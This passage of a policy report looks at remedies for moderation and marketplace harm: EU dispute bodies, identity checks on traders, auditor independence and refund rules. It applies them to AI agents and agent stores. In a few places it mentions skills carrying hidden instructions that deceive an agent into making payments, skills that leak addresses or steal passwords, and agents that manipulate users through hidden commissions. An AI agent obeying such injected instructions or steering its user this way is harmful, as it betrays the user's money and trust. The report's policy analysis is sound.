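Refunds address harm that a platform failed to stop. Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, tested a remedy for the opposite mistake, removing content that should have stayed up. At Tilburg University in the Netherlands, 148 students took turns as platforms and as creators whose content the platforms judged. Each piece of content was a maze, and the platform had 15 seconds to decide whether there was a way through it. If there was, the right decision was to remove it.

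Wrongly leaving something up raised a platform's risk of losing all its earnings from that set of five rounds by ten percentage points. A wrongful removal cost the creator four tokens and normally cost the platform nothing. The creator could pay two tokens to object, but the software ignored three-quarters of all objections.

Under these rules, experienced players got 42% of their first decisions wrong, and 72% of those mistakes were wrongful removals. They made fewer mistakes in the early rounds. As players learned how the game worked, platforms removed more and creators objected less.

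About half of the students then played a version with an outside reviewer. A creator whose objection had failed could pay five tokens for a review. If he won, the platform paid him eight tokens and he recovered the four he had lost through the removal. A review was worth requesting only if his chance of winning was above 5/12, or about 42%, so the fee discouraged hopeless complaints but not strong ones.

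| | Without a reviewer | With a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| First decisions that were wrongful removals | 30% | 19% |
| First decisions that wrongly left something up | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that creators challenged | 12% | 44% |
| Final outcomes that were correct | 58% | 75% |

Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from the reviewer correcting mistakes. Platforms' first decisions became clearly more accurate only for easy mazes, rising from 61% to 74% correct. For harder mazes, the risk of a review made platforms remove less but did not help them judge better. In the threshold model, the penalty for wrongful removal likewise does not improve a platform's judgment if the platform cannot check more carefully.

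The experiment shows what a nearly ideal system could do, because its reviewer never made a mistake and platforms had to obey it. Real reviewers will sometimes be wrong, especially about questions harder than whether a maze has a solution. The reviewer also reduced the platforms' profits by about as much as it raised the creators'.

### Europe's dispute bodies

The European Commission included a similar system in its draft of the Digital Services Act, but the final law changed the design that Fiala and Husovec had tested. Users can take a dispute with a platform to one of eleven certified bodies. *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026) explains that platforms do not have to follow the bodies' decisions, because critics feared that binding ones would privatise the courts. The law still allows a small fee for users, but the bodies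 compete for cases and none now charges one. The Hungarian body dropped its fee of about €10 in March 2026. The platform pays for each case whether it wins or loses.

Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards the number of complaints over their quality. They work with large platforms through an industry group, the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, so they speak partly for the companies that pay, but their point about incentives is still a good one. If a body charges the platform €100 per case regardless of the result, the platform can save money by having fewer disputes, but it pays no more when it loses than when it wins.

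Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) gives the results of one of these bodies, which covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and two smaller services. Between April 2025 and March 2026, it made more than 10,200 decisions. In 72% of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre decided for the user by default. Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. The rate was 52% for content platforms had removed and 63% for content they had left up.

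Counting the defaults as reversals would raise the figure to 88%, but that figure would reflect missing evidence more than bad decisions. People mostly bring cases they expect to win, so even the 59% is not an error rate for moderation in general.

Of these disputes, account suspensions most resemble losing an agent, and the system handled them worst. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspensions but could review fewer than 150, and it decided 35% of those for the user. It says platforms sometimes told it they could not find the post that had led to a suspension. YouTube, which cooperated poorly in 2025, said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*. YouTube has since sent its first cases. The privacy concern would be stronger for agents,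 because an agent's log may contain messages, addresses and purchases.

Users who win a dispute with a platform often see no change in how it handles their content. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* (Eder, Russo and colleagues) reports figures from User Rights, a dispute settlement body based in Berlin. Platforms ended up handling content as User Rights recommended in about 65% of cases overall, but the rate was close to 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok and in fewer than 7% of cases against Meta. Some of the paper's authors work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software, so they have an interest in the system's growth. That interest doesn't explain such a large gap between two platforms. The gap suggests that compliance depends heavily on whether a platform wants to cooperate.

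Giving platforms an early chance to correct their own decisions has worked better. User Rights sends the complainant's explanation to the platform before ruling, and in about 36% of its completed cases the platform reversed its decision at that stage. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another.

The dispute bodies are also slow and handle few cases. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average. In the first half of 2025, the bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission.

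Their review is also limited by the platforms' own rules. In the same period, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions enforced their own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. In those cases, Appeals Centre Europe checks whether the platform followed its own policies. If an agent store's rules banned all agents that compete with the store owner's, a reviewer doing this check would probably find that the store had applied its rules correctly.

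The state can pressure platforms that fail to cooperate, but this takes time. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published on 13 November 2026, lists fees, the exchange of information and the implementation of decisions among the system's main problems. The Commission opened a related case against Meta on 30 April 2024 over the company's tools for reporting content and making internal complaints. It made Meta's commitments binding 31 months later, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports. A small developer whose income depends on one agent could easily go out of business in that time.

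### Identity checks on traders

The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces, except small ones, to identify the traders they admit, because refund duties and appeals do not show regulators who caused the harm. A marketplace must collect a trader's contact details, proof of identity, payment account and any registration number, and make its best efforts to check that they are reliable and complete. It must suspend a trader who fails to correct wrong details, but the trader can challenge the suspension before one of the dispute bodies.

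The US INFORM Consumers Act, in force since June 2023, covers sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods in a year, totaling $5,000 or more. Marketplaces must verify these sellers' bank, tax and contact details. Sellers with annual revenue of $20,000 or more must also disclose their identity to buyers. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can enforce the law. In 2025 Temu agreed to pay $2 million to settle federal claims that it had violated the act.

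No known study compares fraud or unsafe products before and after either law. The nearest evidence is from Meta's tests of advertiser verification. Compulsory verification reduced scam ads where it applied but moved much of the harm to other countries. If only some agent stores checked skills, harmful skills would probably move to the stores that didn't.

Identity checks make it harder for a banned seller to return under a new name, and they give victims someone to sue. They would have helped on ClawHub, where two accounts published most of the malicious packages that Antiy counted. But they do not show whether a charger or a skill is safe, and a criminal with stolen documents may pass them. Suing a developer also does little for victims if he cannot pay for the harm he caused.

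The existing thresholds fit agents badly. The discount skill is free, so its author would never reach $5,000 in sales, and a hobbyist who gives skills away is usually not a trader under EU law. An agent store that copied either rule would check the two developers who sell a shopping agent but miss the stranger whose skill leaks addresses. It would do better to require proof of identity from the author of any skill that can make payments, read messages or reach a large number of users. The store could keep the author's details private unless a court or regulator needed them, since many hobbyists work from home.

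### Who should pay the inspector?

A store can also have outsiders inspect agents or its own checks. These outsiders may depend for work on the companies they inspect, like the auditors under the Digital Services Act and perhaps the certifiers in Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to have an annual pollution audit but chose and paid the auditor themselves. In an experiment published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues changed this arrangement for a random half of the factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than those under the old arrangement to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard. Their factories also polluted less.

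The experiment made several changes at once, so it cannot show which change mattered most. An agent's loyalty is also harder to measure than smoke from a chimney. But a regulator could copy the method for the parts of an agent that are easy to test. It could pick a certifier at random, pay it from a levy on agent providers, and have a second certifier repeat one test in ten.

Making inspectors liable for their mistakes can also keep them honest. In *AI Gatekeepers*, a working paper on firms that check compliance with AI laws, Langenbucher rejects strict liability for these inspectors. The paper covers established auditors and law firms, new specialist companies, and bodies with an official role under an AI law. She objects mainly because even researchers have not agreed on what terms such as "fairness" and "explainability" mean, so inspectors cannot know in advance what a court will expect.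 The public may also believe that a certificate covers far more than the inspector examined. She expects that inspectors facing strict liability would protect themselves with excessive checks.

This argument is strong for a certificate that an agent is "loyal", but weak for a certificate that an agent respects a spending limit, because anyone can test whether an agent with a £40 limit will pay £41. A certifier that skipped this test should be liable for negligence. Holding it liable on that basis would not require strict liability or a settled definition of loyalty.

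Langenbucher proposes disclosure at two levels. Inspectors would publish their testing methods and standards in aggregate, and each inspected system would receive a short certificate or score. Developers would then know what to expect, and outsiders could criticise a weak test without seeing a client's secrets. Inspectors would also need accreditation and rules on independence, modelled on those for the EU's notified bodies, which approve products such as medical devices.

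Nobody has measured the effect of her proposal on AI, but experience with medical devices suggests that accreditation is not enough. The French company PIP sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone until 2010, although the notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. PIP had chosen and paid its inspector, and it hid the silicone during announced visits. The EU later required unannounced inspections. AI agents need them too, because a developer can change an agent's instructions within minutes of a test.

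### Applying the safeguards to agents

The four safeguards differ in who pays for a mistake and in how much they reveal about the harm.

| Safeguard | Who bears the loss? | Does anyone count the harm? | Who can appeal? | Can the state step in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK scam refunds | Usually the two banks, half each | Yes, in pounds and for each large bank | The victim, to the financial ombudsman | Yes, the regulator sets and enforces the duty |
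| EU dispute bodies | The person whom the decision harmed; the platform pays only for the case | No, only disputes and outcomes | Users who lost content or an account, and people who reported content | Yes, but it acts on the platform's system rather than on single cases |
| Identity checks on traders | Usually the buyer, unless she can recover from the trader | No | In the EU, a trader whom the platform refuses or suspends | Yes, with fines |
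| Certifiers and auditors | Usually the victim | Only if the test measures it | Usually only the company under inspection | Yes, if it accredits the inspector |

Refund rules for unauthorised purchases can easily be extended to AI agents because the amount lost is known, the bank has a record of the payment, and the user usually notices it. If an agent spends £60 when its limit is £40, its provider or the bank should refund the user first and argue about the cause afterwards, as the EU court required a Polish woman's bank to do. A clear record of the limit would settle most such claims.

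Other purchases are less clear. Britain's duty covers a person whom a fraudster deceives into making a payment, but a hidden instruction in a skill deceives the agent, possibly without the user's knowledge. A bank could argue that the user authorised the agent and therefore the payment. Lawmakers should settle this before such claims become common, because the rules for unauthorised payments are more generous than those for scams. Neither set of rules covers the kettle with the wrong plug, which is an ordinary dispute about goods.

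How much of the loss from fraud each company bears also matters. Suppose a provider earns £2 on every £40 sale and must refund half of each fraudulent one. It loses £20 when a seller cheats, so it still makes money from a seller who cheats fewer than one buyer in ten. If it had to refund the full £40, it would lose money on any seller who cheated more than one buyer in twenty. A provider that chooses the seller for the user should probably bear more than half of the loss.

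Appeal safeguards carry over only partly to AI agents. A refundable deposit would suit the two developers, whose income depends on their agent, but even €10 might stop a hobbyist from defending a free skill. If the EU's default decisions were binding, they would be risky for agents, because a store that missed a deadline might have to restore a skill that steals passwords. It would be safer to make the store pay the developer a fixed sum for each week its evidence is late, and to keep the skill offline until someone has reviewed it.

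Lost privacy is much harder to compensate. A leaked address may lead to nothing, to unwanted post or to a stalker, and the user may never learn which company leaked it. One solution is a fixed payment that doesn't depend on proving the damage. Illinois, for example, lets people claim $1,000 when a company negligently misuses their fingerprints or other biometric data. If the payment were £100 per address, a store whose discount skill gained 500 new users a day would owe another £50,000 for every day it left the skill up. A payment that large would have to come with a penalty for wrongful removal, or the store would remove free skills too readily.

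Manipulation is harder still to compensate, because someone has to prove it happened before anyone can calculate the loss. Test purchases could show that an agent's users paid an average of £1.50 too much because of a hidden commission, and a regulator could order a refund of that amount for all of them. But no receipt shows what a user lost if her agent persuaded her to buy something she had not wanted. Refunds to users also don't compensate outsiders, such as restaurants whose tables an agent books and then cancels. Outsiders would need their own right to complain to the provider and to claim the cost of the empty tables.
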